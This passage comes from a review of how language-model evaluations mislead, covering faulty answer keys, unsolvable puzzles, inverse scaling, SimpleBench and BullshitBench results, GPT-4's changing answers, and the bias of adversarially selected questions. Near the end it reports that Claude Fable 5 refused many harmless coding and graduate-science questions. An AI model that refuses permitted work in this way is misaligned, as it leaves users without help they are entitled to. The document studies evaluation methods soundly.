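A prompt that asks for conditions makes a model more likely to mention the constraint even where it doesn't apply, and a judge could mistake the mention for the final choice. The researchers don't give this explanation, and the questions also differed between the studies, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. But the study's figures for extended reasoning include an impossible accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on controls. Its conclusion that no prompt can repair these failures without making models over-cautious needs better evidence.

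### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Matched controls can't correct a faulty answer key. Dentella and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models understand short, simple statements less well than people do. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same questions in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* and found problems with both the answer key and the human baseline.

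In one item, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether Mary was kissed "in this context". The answer key lists "no" as correct, but a reader could reasonably suppose that one of them kissed her back, and the text doesn't rule this out. Forty percent of the items ask about kissing, hugging or greeting, which are usually mutual.

People made more errors on these items than on the rest, and so did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models. This suggests that people and models were drawing the same everyday inference, which the answer key counts as a mistake. Losing track of who did what to whom would not obviously explain why the models' errors cluster on these verbs. Two coders also re-marked the models' longer answers and judged the original marking ungenerous or wrong in 25% of cases.

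The argument about the human baseline is weaker. Goldberg and colleagues tested 120 people. Half saw each statement and its question on one page, and the other half could not look back at the statement. Accuracy was 85.2% with rereading and 73.0% without it. GPT-4 (81%) and Falcon-180B-Chat (76%) beat only the people who couldn't reread, while OpenAI's o1 (100%) beat both groups. The researchers prefer the test without rereading because it resembles ordinary comprehension, in which people mostly reread a sentence when they have failed to understand it. But a model has the whole statement available while it answers, so people who can reread are the fairer comparison.

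Some answer keys follow an expert standard that the question doesn't mention. Naming the standard is fairer than expecting a model to guess it. Dentella and colleagues had also tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the grammar of seven sentences and criticised the models for misjudging most of them, but Goldberg and colleagues found that ordinary people's average ratings disagreed with the key on six of the seven. One was "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." Linguists count it as grammatical, since it means that the clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack, but people gave it an average rating of 1.44 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the prompt asked for the ratings that professional linguists would give, GPT-4o matched the key on five of seven similar sentences.

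The published version of the study, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), argues that the original comparison overestimated people and underestimated models.

### Puzzles that have no solution

An unsolvable question can make every possible answer look like a failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero once puzzles passed a certain size. In one puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were up to three pairs, and three people when there were more.

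Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the general rule. A boat that holds k people can get any number of pairs across if k is at least 4, but otherwise at most 2k − 1 pairs, so the limit for k = 3 is five. The prompt's question about how everyone should cross therefore had a false premise when there were six pairs, yet the scoring program accepted only a list of moves that got everyone across.

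Lawsen also wrote that the models scored zero for recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gave no examples of a model doing this. A model that invented an illegal crossing would also have scored zero, so the scores on these puzzles don't measure how well the models reasoned. Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and Lawsen, as quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), intended it as satire. Neither fact affects the objection about the boat, which is a mathematical result that anyone can check.

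Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs in a revision of their paper. They replied that their main finding still holds because accuracy mostly collapses at three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so failure on it is fair evidence about the models they tested, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the finding doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, ten times each. It had little trouble with two-person boats but struggled with four and five pairs in a three-person boat.

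Gemini 2.5 Pro also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but a simple method works here. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, so the model doesn't have to plan ahead. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

The faulty river puzzles don't invalidate the paper's other results. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Lawsen attributed the failures on large stacks to limits on answer length. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, which take at least 255 moves, the first illegal move came around move 40. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail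 at around eight disks.

An unsolvable puzzle can be a good test if the prompt allows "impossible" as an answer and the evaluator includes a solvable control. For example, the river-crossing puzzle with six pairs is unsolvable if the boat holds three people, but a boat that holds four would make it an easy control. An evaluator could then compare how often a model answers "impossible" to each version. A model that answered "impossible" every time would have a selectivity of zero. None of the three papers tested models this way.

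## How sensitivity has changed across model generations

Newer models usually resist misleading questions better than older ones, but progress has been uneven and has sometimes reversed. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided more of the traps in SaliTrap than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but Mistral Medium 3.5 did worse on Horrocks's car wash question than the version before it. Researchers first documented such reversals by comparing models of different sizes.

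### When larger models did worse

By 2022, developers had found that larger language models predicted text better and did better on most tests. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest attracted 99 submissions, of which 11 won a prize. The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The largest model used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as the smallest.

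In one winning task, Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and the familiar ending, "fonder". Another task redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. A third adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions, asking, for example, whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon.

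In Hindsight Neglect, the misleading element is a set of worked examples. Each describes a bet and asks whether the person was right to take it. In all ten examples, the good bets win and the bad ones lose. The final question then describes David, who has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, and who happens to win. On average, the bet loses

0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5 = 46.70 dollars,

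so David was wrong to take it. A model that has picked up the pattern in the examples will answer that David was right, because he won.

The answer keys were sound, since people agreed with them on at least 98% of the items checked in every task. But the Modus Tollens task was flawed because "yes" was the right answer to every item. For example, the model reads that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog, and must say whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. Small models scored nearly 100% and large ones nearly 0%. The small models' scores are no evidence that they could follow the logic, because a model that answers "yes" to everything would also score 100%.

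McKenzie and colleagues attribute several of the declines to a "distractor task", an easier task that a model can perform instead of the real one. For the beagle question, the distractor task is to recall that a beagle is a dog, and the real task is to apply the word "not" as well. A small model can do neither, so it guesses and scores about 50%. A medium-sized model recalls that a beagle is a dog but overlooks the negation, so it confidently chooses "dog" and scores well below 50%. A model that can also handle the negation should score close to 100%.

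If this is right, accuracy can fall while ability grows. The medium-sized model encodes more information about beagles than the small one, and that extra information leads it to the wrong answer.

### Declines that turned around

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran four sizes of Google's PaLM on the contest's 11 winning tasks. The largest version had 540 billion parameters and had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six of the tasks, including Memo Trap and Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell and then rose again as the model grew. Performance kept getting worse on four tasks, including the one that redefines π, and improved steadily on one.

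Wei and colleagues also favour the distractor explanation, but they call it speculative and did not test it. On Memo Trap and the negated questions, the largest PaLM still scored below a much smaller one, so an upturn does not mean that the largest model had solved a task.

Performance depended on the prompt as well as model size. When Wei and colleagues added a single solved example, scores on the four tasks that had kept falling as models grew either rose at the largest size or levelled off. An example with written reasoning brought PaLM close to 100% on Modus Tollens at every size, but the example also ended in "yes", the right answer to every other item, which makes the result less impressive.

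On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. The distractor explanation fits the Hindsight Neglect result, since a more capable model can work out which task is intended. It fits the Memo Trap result less well, because a larger model remembers famous phrases better, and its ability to set them aside may not grow as fast.

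Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help either. One task gives a model a sentence with a typing error and tells it to repeat the sentence exactly. Larger models wrongly corrected the error more often, and accuracy fell more steeply with size in two series that developers had trained further to give answers people prefer.

Contestants were looking for declines, so the contest can't show how common they are. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) searched ordinary benchmarks and found 115 problems on which larger open-weight models did worse than smaller ones. Such problems made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with at least 70 billion parameters scored 41% to 54%, compared with 48% to 68% for smaller ones. The gap is partly due to selecting problems that larger models had failed. Limiting the length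 of the answers reversed the ranking, so the larger models may have been able to solve the problems but made mistakes when their answers were long.

### Intuitive errors that came and went

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles, to see whether people check their first impressions. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Hu and Frank's problem about the chair and the coat works in a similar way.

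Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's models 150 new puzzles of three kinds. The first kind is modeled on the bat-and-ball problem. In the second, the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and in the third, when a patch that doubles in size every day covered half a lake. The researchers separately recorded how often each model gave the tempting wrong answer, and also tested 455 people on a few puzzles each.

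| | Correct (%) | Tempting answer (%) | Other wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (curie) | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |

Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, mostly gave answers that made little sense. Davinci-003 could follow the puzzles well enough to give the intuitive wrong answer, and did so more often than people. ChatGPT mostly avoided that answer. The distractor explanation predicts this sequence, and davinci-003's results are the best evidence for it. The fall in accuracy from 15% for Curie to 5% for davinci-003 is weaker evidence, because Curie got almost all of its correct answers by repeating the most frequent number in the widget puzzles, which happens to be right.

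ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, while GPT-3 (davinci-003) gave short replies. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88% with GPT-4 and did not change significantly with GPT-3.5. Written reasoning therefore can't account for most of the improvement over GPT-3.

The reverse experiment was less successful. Instructing davinci-003 to use algebra cut its tempting wrong answers from 80% to 29%, but raised its accuracy only to 28%, because it made other mistakes far more often.

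*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) reports that davinci-003's accuracy rose to between 86% and 100% when the misleading phrases were removed from the puzzles. The edits also changed the problems, so the gain may not be due to framing. In one original puzzle, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but davinci-003 answered $160. In the edited version, the food processor costs $40, so $160 is correct. The model could have subtracted 40 from 200 both times, so its perfect score on the edited puzzles of this kind doesn't show that it could solve the originals.

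Hagendorff and Fabi's questions with false premises, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills, are better evidence. Davinci-003 accepted 72% of the false premises, although it knew the relevant facts in every case when they asked about them separately. ChatGPT accepted 16% and GPT-4 8%. The later models therefore probably did better because they were better at using such knowledge to question the premise.

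A changed version of the bat-and-ball puzzle can also mislead a model that has learned the famous answer of 5 cents. For a personal test of two Claude models in *Claude Fable 5*, 3h4x (2026) changed the puzzle so that the bat costs exactly $1.00, which makes 10 cents the right answer. Davinci-003's habit of subtracting would have produced that answer.

### SimpleBench

A benchmark that stays the same for two years makes successive models easier to compare. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions, with six options each. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times, and the standard prompt tells it to pick the "most realistic answer". That phrase may signal that some options only look right.

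The first leading score on SimpleBench was 41.7%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. According to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025. Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks benchmark records, reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 81.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6%. On 8 September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro was second with 86.5%, according to *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit. The table also includes a GPT-5.2 score from the news site Aigazine.

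| Developer | SimpleBench scores of successive models (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 17.8, o1-preview 41.7, o3 53.1, GPT-5 56.7, GPT-5.1 53.2, GPT-5.2 45.8, GPT-6 Astra 83.6 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 27.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.4, Gemini 3 Pro 76.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41.4, Claude 4 Opus 58.8, Claude 4.1 Opus 60.0, Claude Opus 4.5 62.0, Claude Fable 5 81.9, Claude Fable 5.1 86.6 |

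OpenAI's scores fell twice in a row after GPT-5. The first drop, of 3.5 points, amounts to about seven questions and could come from small differences in how the models ran. OpenAI's o1 varied by a similar amount between its high reasoning setting (40.1%) and its medium one (36.7%). The 11-point drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is harder to explain this way, although a difference in settings might account for part of it. GPT-6 Astra then scored higher than GPT-5.

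Another apparent reversal comes from comparing different product lines. Within Anthropic's Sonnet line, the score rose from 45.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 54.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored below the older Claude 4.1 Opus, but Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line.

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 10.7% on SimpleBench. Random guessing among six options would give about 17%, so the wrong options evidently drew it away from the right ones. Recent scores are harder to interpret because SimpleBench has no versions of its questions without the misleading framing. A higher score could mean that a model is harder to mislead, that it reasons better about space and time, or both.

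SimpleBench's introduction still states that people outperform every model it has tested, and lists Claude Fable as the best model, at 81.9%. The September scores made that statement out of date. Tabbit's list matches SimpleBench's own page on the scores for Claude Fable 5 and for people, which suggests that Tabbit copied the leaderboard accurately.

The human score of 83.7% is too imprecise to show whether Claude Fable 5 trails people or Claude Fable 5.1 leads them. It comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if their 225 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points in each direction, and the resulting range of 79% to 89% includes both models' scores.

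### BullshitBench

Progress has been less even on questions that make no sense. BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, tests whether models object to nonsense phrased in professional language. One question treats the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a board resolution as a measurable quantity, although lawyers have no such concept. The second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models mark each response green if it clearly rejects the premise, amber if it objects but still goes along with it, and red if it treats the question as valid.

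Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, reports the share of green responses:

| Developer | Clear rejections by successive models (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 12, o3 26, GPT-5.4 48 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 15, Gemini 2.5 Pro 20, Gemini 3 Pro 48, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 43, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79, Claude Sonnet 4.6 91 |

OpenAI's score quadrupled and Google's more than doubled even after the latest drop, so Arena understates their progress when it concludes that their models "have not improved much". Anthropic's models started higher and gained the most, which Arena attributes to particular training choices. Models with more parameters tended to score higher, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, scored only 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%.

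Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro on BullshitBench but 3 points higher on SimpleBench. A new version can therefore get worse at one kind of tricky question while getting better at another.

In May 2026, Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5 to his page for *BullshitBench v2*. The model clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. It clearly rejected fewer questions than GPT-5.4, but it raised some objection to 73. The two models are also different products, because OpenAI tunes its chat models for conversation.

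### Noticing nonsense and answering anyway

The low score for partial challenges is part of a dispute over what BullshitBench measures. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* analyses 8,000 responses and argues that the marking instructions confuse noticing the nonsense with refusing to go along with it. A model gets zero for a response that interprets the invented term as a metaphor and then answers the question, the same score as if it had noticed nothing.

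In response to the "Fiduciary Intensity" question, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that this "is not a standard legal term", but then proposed a definition and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the response zero. Even with the caveat, a user could easily come away believing that lawyers measure "Fiduciary Intensity".

In the critique's search of the 3,242 responses marked red, 194 (6%) contained explicit phrases such as "not a real concept". Adding words such as "metaphor" and "analogy" to the search raised the share to 25%, but those words were more common in red responses than in green ones, so they are poor evidence that a model had detected a problem.

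The 6% is too small to explain the differences between developers. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's models averaged 1.35 and OpenAI's 0.77. Giving those 194 responses one point each, as in the critique, raised both averages by about 0.01. But the count misses models that noticed the nonsense and didn't say so in their response, as often happened in RPCBench.

A second objection is that long responses could be at a disadvantage, because judges have to decide whether a response's answer outweighs its objection to the question. Reasoning made Claude's responses slightly shorter on average and other models' responses longer, and responses that grew longer tended to lose marks. But this correlation doesn't show that length itself lowered their marks, because a model that accepts a nonsense question goes on to answer it, which naturally takes more words than a refusal.

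The critique's main example is weak for the same reason. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected a legal question with the words "There is zero attributable elasticity". When reasoning was enabled, it called the question "magnificent" and answered it at length. The critique presents the second response as evidence of deeper understanding, but the passages it quotes from that response don't suggest that the model recognised the question as nonsense.

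Bias among the judges doesn't explain Anthropic's lead either. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models higher than the other two judges did, but the Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the others did.

The critique itself gives a defence of the marking, which is that the user sees only the response. Someone who asks about an invented medical concept and receives a treatment plan is not helped by the model having recognised the invention. This is a good reason to count such a response as a failure, but it doesn't justify calling the result a "detection rate", as the benchmark's charts do. The name of the green category, "Clear pushback", is more accurate.

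All 100 questions are nonsense, so there are no controls, and better marking can't make up for that. Part of the increase across Claude versions could come from greater suspicion of unfamiliar terms. Testing the models on sensible questions with equally obscure wording would show how much.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known claim that a model got worse concerns a task with no misleading wording. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told them to think step by step. Half of the numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, barely better than chance.

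The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the drop in accuracy reflected a changed default answer rather than a lost capability. The June version's answers fit that explanation, since it called almost every number composite (not prime). The published breakdown implies that it was right about nearly all the composite numbers and only about 2% of the primes. Its accuracy would therefore have ranged from about 2% on a test made up entirely of primes to nearly 100% on one made up entirely of composites.

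The March version, however, identified most primes and most composites correctly, so it was not just repeating a default answer. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou read its working for eight numbers, the method was mostly sound. The main change was that the June version no longer wrote out any working. The average response shrank from 638 characters to 4, roughly the length of "[No]".

Results from a second task help to separate the two explanations. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The table compares prompts that asked for step-by-step working with prompts that didn't. For happy numbers, the figures without working are the figures with working minus the reported gains.

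| Model and task | March, no working (%) | March, step by step (%) | June, no working (%) | June, step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes | 59.6 | 84.0 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 27.0 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 35.2 |
| GPT-3.5, primes | 50.5 | 49.6 | 60.4 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | 32.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 48.2 |

Without the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 9 points on primes and rose by 5 on happy numbers. The large losses appear only with that prompt, which the June version did not follow. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that the scores don't establish a lost capability. It doesn't prove that the capability survived, because the June version never wrote out its working in the experiment. Either way, developers whose software relied on the old prompt got less accurate results.

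GPT-3.5's improvement on primes also came partly from a change in how it answered. In March, it tended to write "No" first and then work through the steps, sometimes concluding correctly that the number was prime. Those responses were marked wrong because the first word counted as the answer. In June, it usually wrote the steps first.

A similar problem arose with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.8% on a software engineering test after Anthropic re-released it, about 10 points lower than at its debut in June. Anthropic had added a safety filter that blocked some harmless coding requests and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The lower score therefore reflects the service customers received and is poor evidence that Fable 5 had become worse at programming.

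How an evaluator scores refusals can matter even more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference implies that Fable 5 refused more than a third of the questions. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts every refusal as a wrong answer.

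## How choosing questions that a model failed biases a test

A model's score also depends on which questions the test's designers kept. Many designers write more questions than they need, run one or more existing models on them, discard the questions that the models answer correctly and publish the rest. Keeping a question because a model failed it is adversarial selection, and that model is the reference model. Wu and colleagues chose SaliTrap's requests roughly this way. Adversarial selection makes a test harder, but also biases it against the reference model.

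### Two equally able models

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. Their errors are independent, so B is no more likely to fail a question that A failed than any other question. The designers run model A and keep the 200 questions it failed.

Model A scores 0% on this test. Model B still has an 80% chance on each question, so it gets about 160 of the 200 right, or about 80%. The models are equally able, and their scores would have been reversed if B had been the reference model.

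Real models share many of their errors. If B had also failed 100 of the 200 questions, it would have scored 50%. A new model can therefore do well on such a test by making different errors from the reference model, even if it makes just as many overall.

Some of A's failures may also have been bad luck. Say that A always solves 700 of the candidates, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 200 half the time, which still gives about 800 correct answers per run. The designers will keep the 100 questions that A can't solve and about 100 that it solves half the time. When they run A again on the finished test, it will solve about 50 of the second group, and its score will rise from 0% to about 25%. An identical model released under a new version number would seem to have improved by about 25 points.

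Repeated sampling reduces this effect. If the designers keep only the questions that A fails five times in a row, about 6 of the 200 unreliable ones will remain, and A will score about 3% on a rerun.

Models also scored above zero on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Contributors' questions went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed them or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Eight models then scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on the finished test. Phan and colleagues attribute these nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers. Randomness can explain the scores of the models used to select the questions, but a model that wasn't used can also gain points by making different errors.

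### Early adversarial tests

For *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), paid workers read a passage and wrote statements meant to fool a model. The model had to label each statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, and the model labeled as correct a statement that they are also good for ranged combat. The test sets contain only statements that the model labeled wrongly, as confirmed by other workers.

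In the first of three rounds, the reference model was BERT, which scored 0% on that round's test. RoBERTa, a stronger model with the same task training, scored 47.6%. Nie and colleagues then gave RoBERTa more training and used several copies of it as the reference for the second round. It scored 19.3% on the new test, while a version of BERT scored 32.6%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing. On MNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill, RoBERTa scored 90.9% and BERT scored 86.3%.

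The models failed far less often than these scores suggest, even when people were trying to fool them. Only 18.3% of the statements that workers wrote in the first round led to confirmed model errors, and the rate fell to 8.1% and 8.6% in the later rounds.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that invite common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. They ran that model several times on their first questions and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model, although by then they knew what kinds of questions it tended to get wrong.

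Larger models were generally less truthful on the full set of 817 questions. The filter targeted the largest GPT-3 model and could have caused this, so Lin and colleagues ran three checks. First, larger GPT-Neo/J models were also less truthful, though these models weren't used in the filtering. Second, they changed one to three words in some questions to remove the misconception, and larger models did better on these controls. Third, paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the scores.

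Odd phrasing therefore can't explain most of the failures, and the misconceptions also misled models other than the reference model. But GPT-Neo/J was trained on text similar to GPT-3's and probably made many of the same errors, so these checks don't measure how much the filter lowered GPT-3's own score.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured that kind of penalty for 18 models. For each model, they filtered four existing tests by training simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions and removing the questions that the classifiers usually got right. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the tests were filtered with its own representations, and none rose.

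Filtering with stronger models also made the tests harder for most other models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Some of these changes are noise, because a few answers can change a ranking when all the scores are between 35% and 45%.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting questions a reference model fails is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. A developer could raise a new model's rank by training it on text that the reference model never saw, so that it makes different mistakes. The filter also removes questions that test skills the reference model has mastered, so the test may not show that a later model has lost one of them.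 Bowman and Dahl see more value in occasional contests that compare several models by how hard it is to find valid questions that each one gets wrong. Each model would then face questions aimed at its own weaknesses.

### Recent measurements

Designers still choose questions that models failed, though sometimes they use milder forms of the method. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) revised whole tasks until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. One of these models could solve longer logical expressions by evaluating them as computer code, so the researchers replaced parts of the expressions with text. Choosing whole tasks instead of single questions reduces the effect of chance failures, but it can still tailor a test to the weaknesses of the models used to design it.

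Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, measured the bias directly. They started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models failed. They also repeated the selection with one model left out and tested that model on the questions selected without it. The last column below shows the difference between the model's scores on the two selections.

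| Model | All candidates (%) | Selected by the other six (%) | Selected by all seven (%) | Cost of its own failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.3 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2 | 52.9 | 46.9 | 6.0 |

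Llama 3.3 lost the most because it failed 191 questions that no other model failed. Including it in the selection added those 191 wrong answers to its total and no right ones. Mistral-Large had only 17 such questions. The losses are much smaller than in the example with models A and B because the questions were selected using seven models, and no single model's failures make up much of the test.

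The ranking of the seven models couldn't change, because all seven had answered the discarded questions correctly, but a model outside the group can still gain an advantage. Qwen3.8-27B scored 72.0% on all the candidate questions, 1.9 points below Gemma 4, but the two tied at 59.0% on the published test. The published figures imply that the selection removed about 51 of Qwen's errors and none of Gemma's.

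A single reference model can have a larger effect. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to remove guessable questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four answer options for each question, in eight different orders. Ovcharov kept 8,128 of the 11,990 questions, which were nearly all the ones Haiku guessed correctly in at most four of the eight orders.

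Haiku guessed only 20.4% of the remaining questions correctly, below the 25% expected by chance, because the filter tended to keep questions where Haiku preferred a wrong option. GPT-5.6 guessed 51.5% correctly. Much of that difference reflects GPT-5.6's greater ability to recognise sound legal statements rather than selection bias. Models that tended to pick the same options as Haiku had a larger difference between their scores on the discarded and retained questions. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but only 0.58 without the one that nearly always answered "A".

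Choosing questions that a weak model failed may do little to make a test harder for strong models. *MedPRMBench* (2026) includes a hard subset built partly from medical questions that GPT-4o-mini failed all eight times it tried them. Nine leading models scored only 1.5 points lower on this subset, on average. However, the models had to find errors in worked solutions, which isn't necessarily harder when the question is harder to answer.

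### Faulty questions survive the filter

Adversarial selection keeps nearly all questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys and that the reference model solves 80% of the rest. The designers keep the 196 sound questions that the model failed and the 20 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 2% to 9%. If the reference model instead solves 95% of the sound questions, only 49 of them remain, and 29% of the test is faulty.

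Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the model they used to filter questions, the less human annotators had agreed on the answers to the remaining ones. Those questions could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Reviewers have since found many errors in Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. After the corrections in *HLE-Verified* (2026), eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the text or answer had been wrong, so some correct answers had evidently been marked wrong on the original test.

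Human review after the filter can catch these faults. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a test about architecture, researchers ran four models on 2,200 candidate questions and manually reviewed the 1,013 that at most two models got right. They treated the 147 that every model failed as possibly difficult, ambiguous or invalid.

### What adversarial tests are good for

A confirmed failure proves that a weakness exists, even if the test exaggerates how common it is. The weaknesses exposed by Adversarial NLI and TruthfulQA also appeared in models that weren't used to select the questions. Nie and colleagues add that designers can keep such a test useful by collecting new errors from successively stronger models. These are good reasons to use the method to find weaknesses, but estimating how often models fail in use requires a representative sample of real questions. Lin and colleagues warn that TruthfulQA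 may overestimate or underestimate how truthful deployed systems are.

Adversarial tests can also keep distinguishing between models after easier tests have stopped doing so. Huang and colleagues fixed their group of seven models on 24 August 2026, when those models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. The test still separated the models on their public ranking on 14 October, but by then 22 of the 108 had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%.

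Designers can make a test hard without singling out one model by choosing questions of medium difficulty for a large group of models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the most useful tasks for ranking agents are those that about half of them pass, and that tasks nearly all of them fail add little. Publishing the number of discarded candidates would also help readers interpret scores, because a model that scores 0% on a test's 200 questions may have solved 800 others that the designers discarded.

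### When a trick question becomes famous

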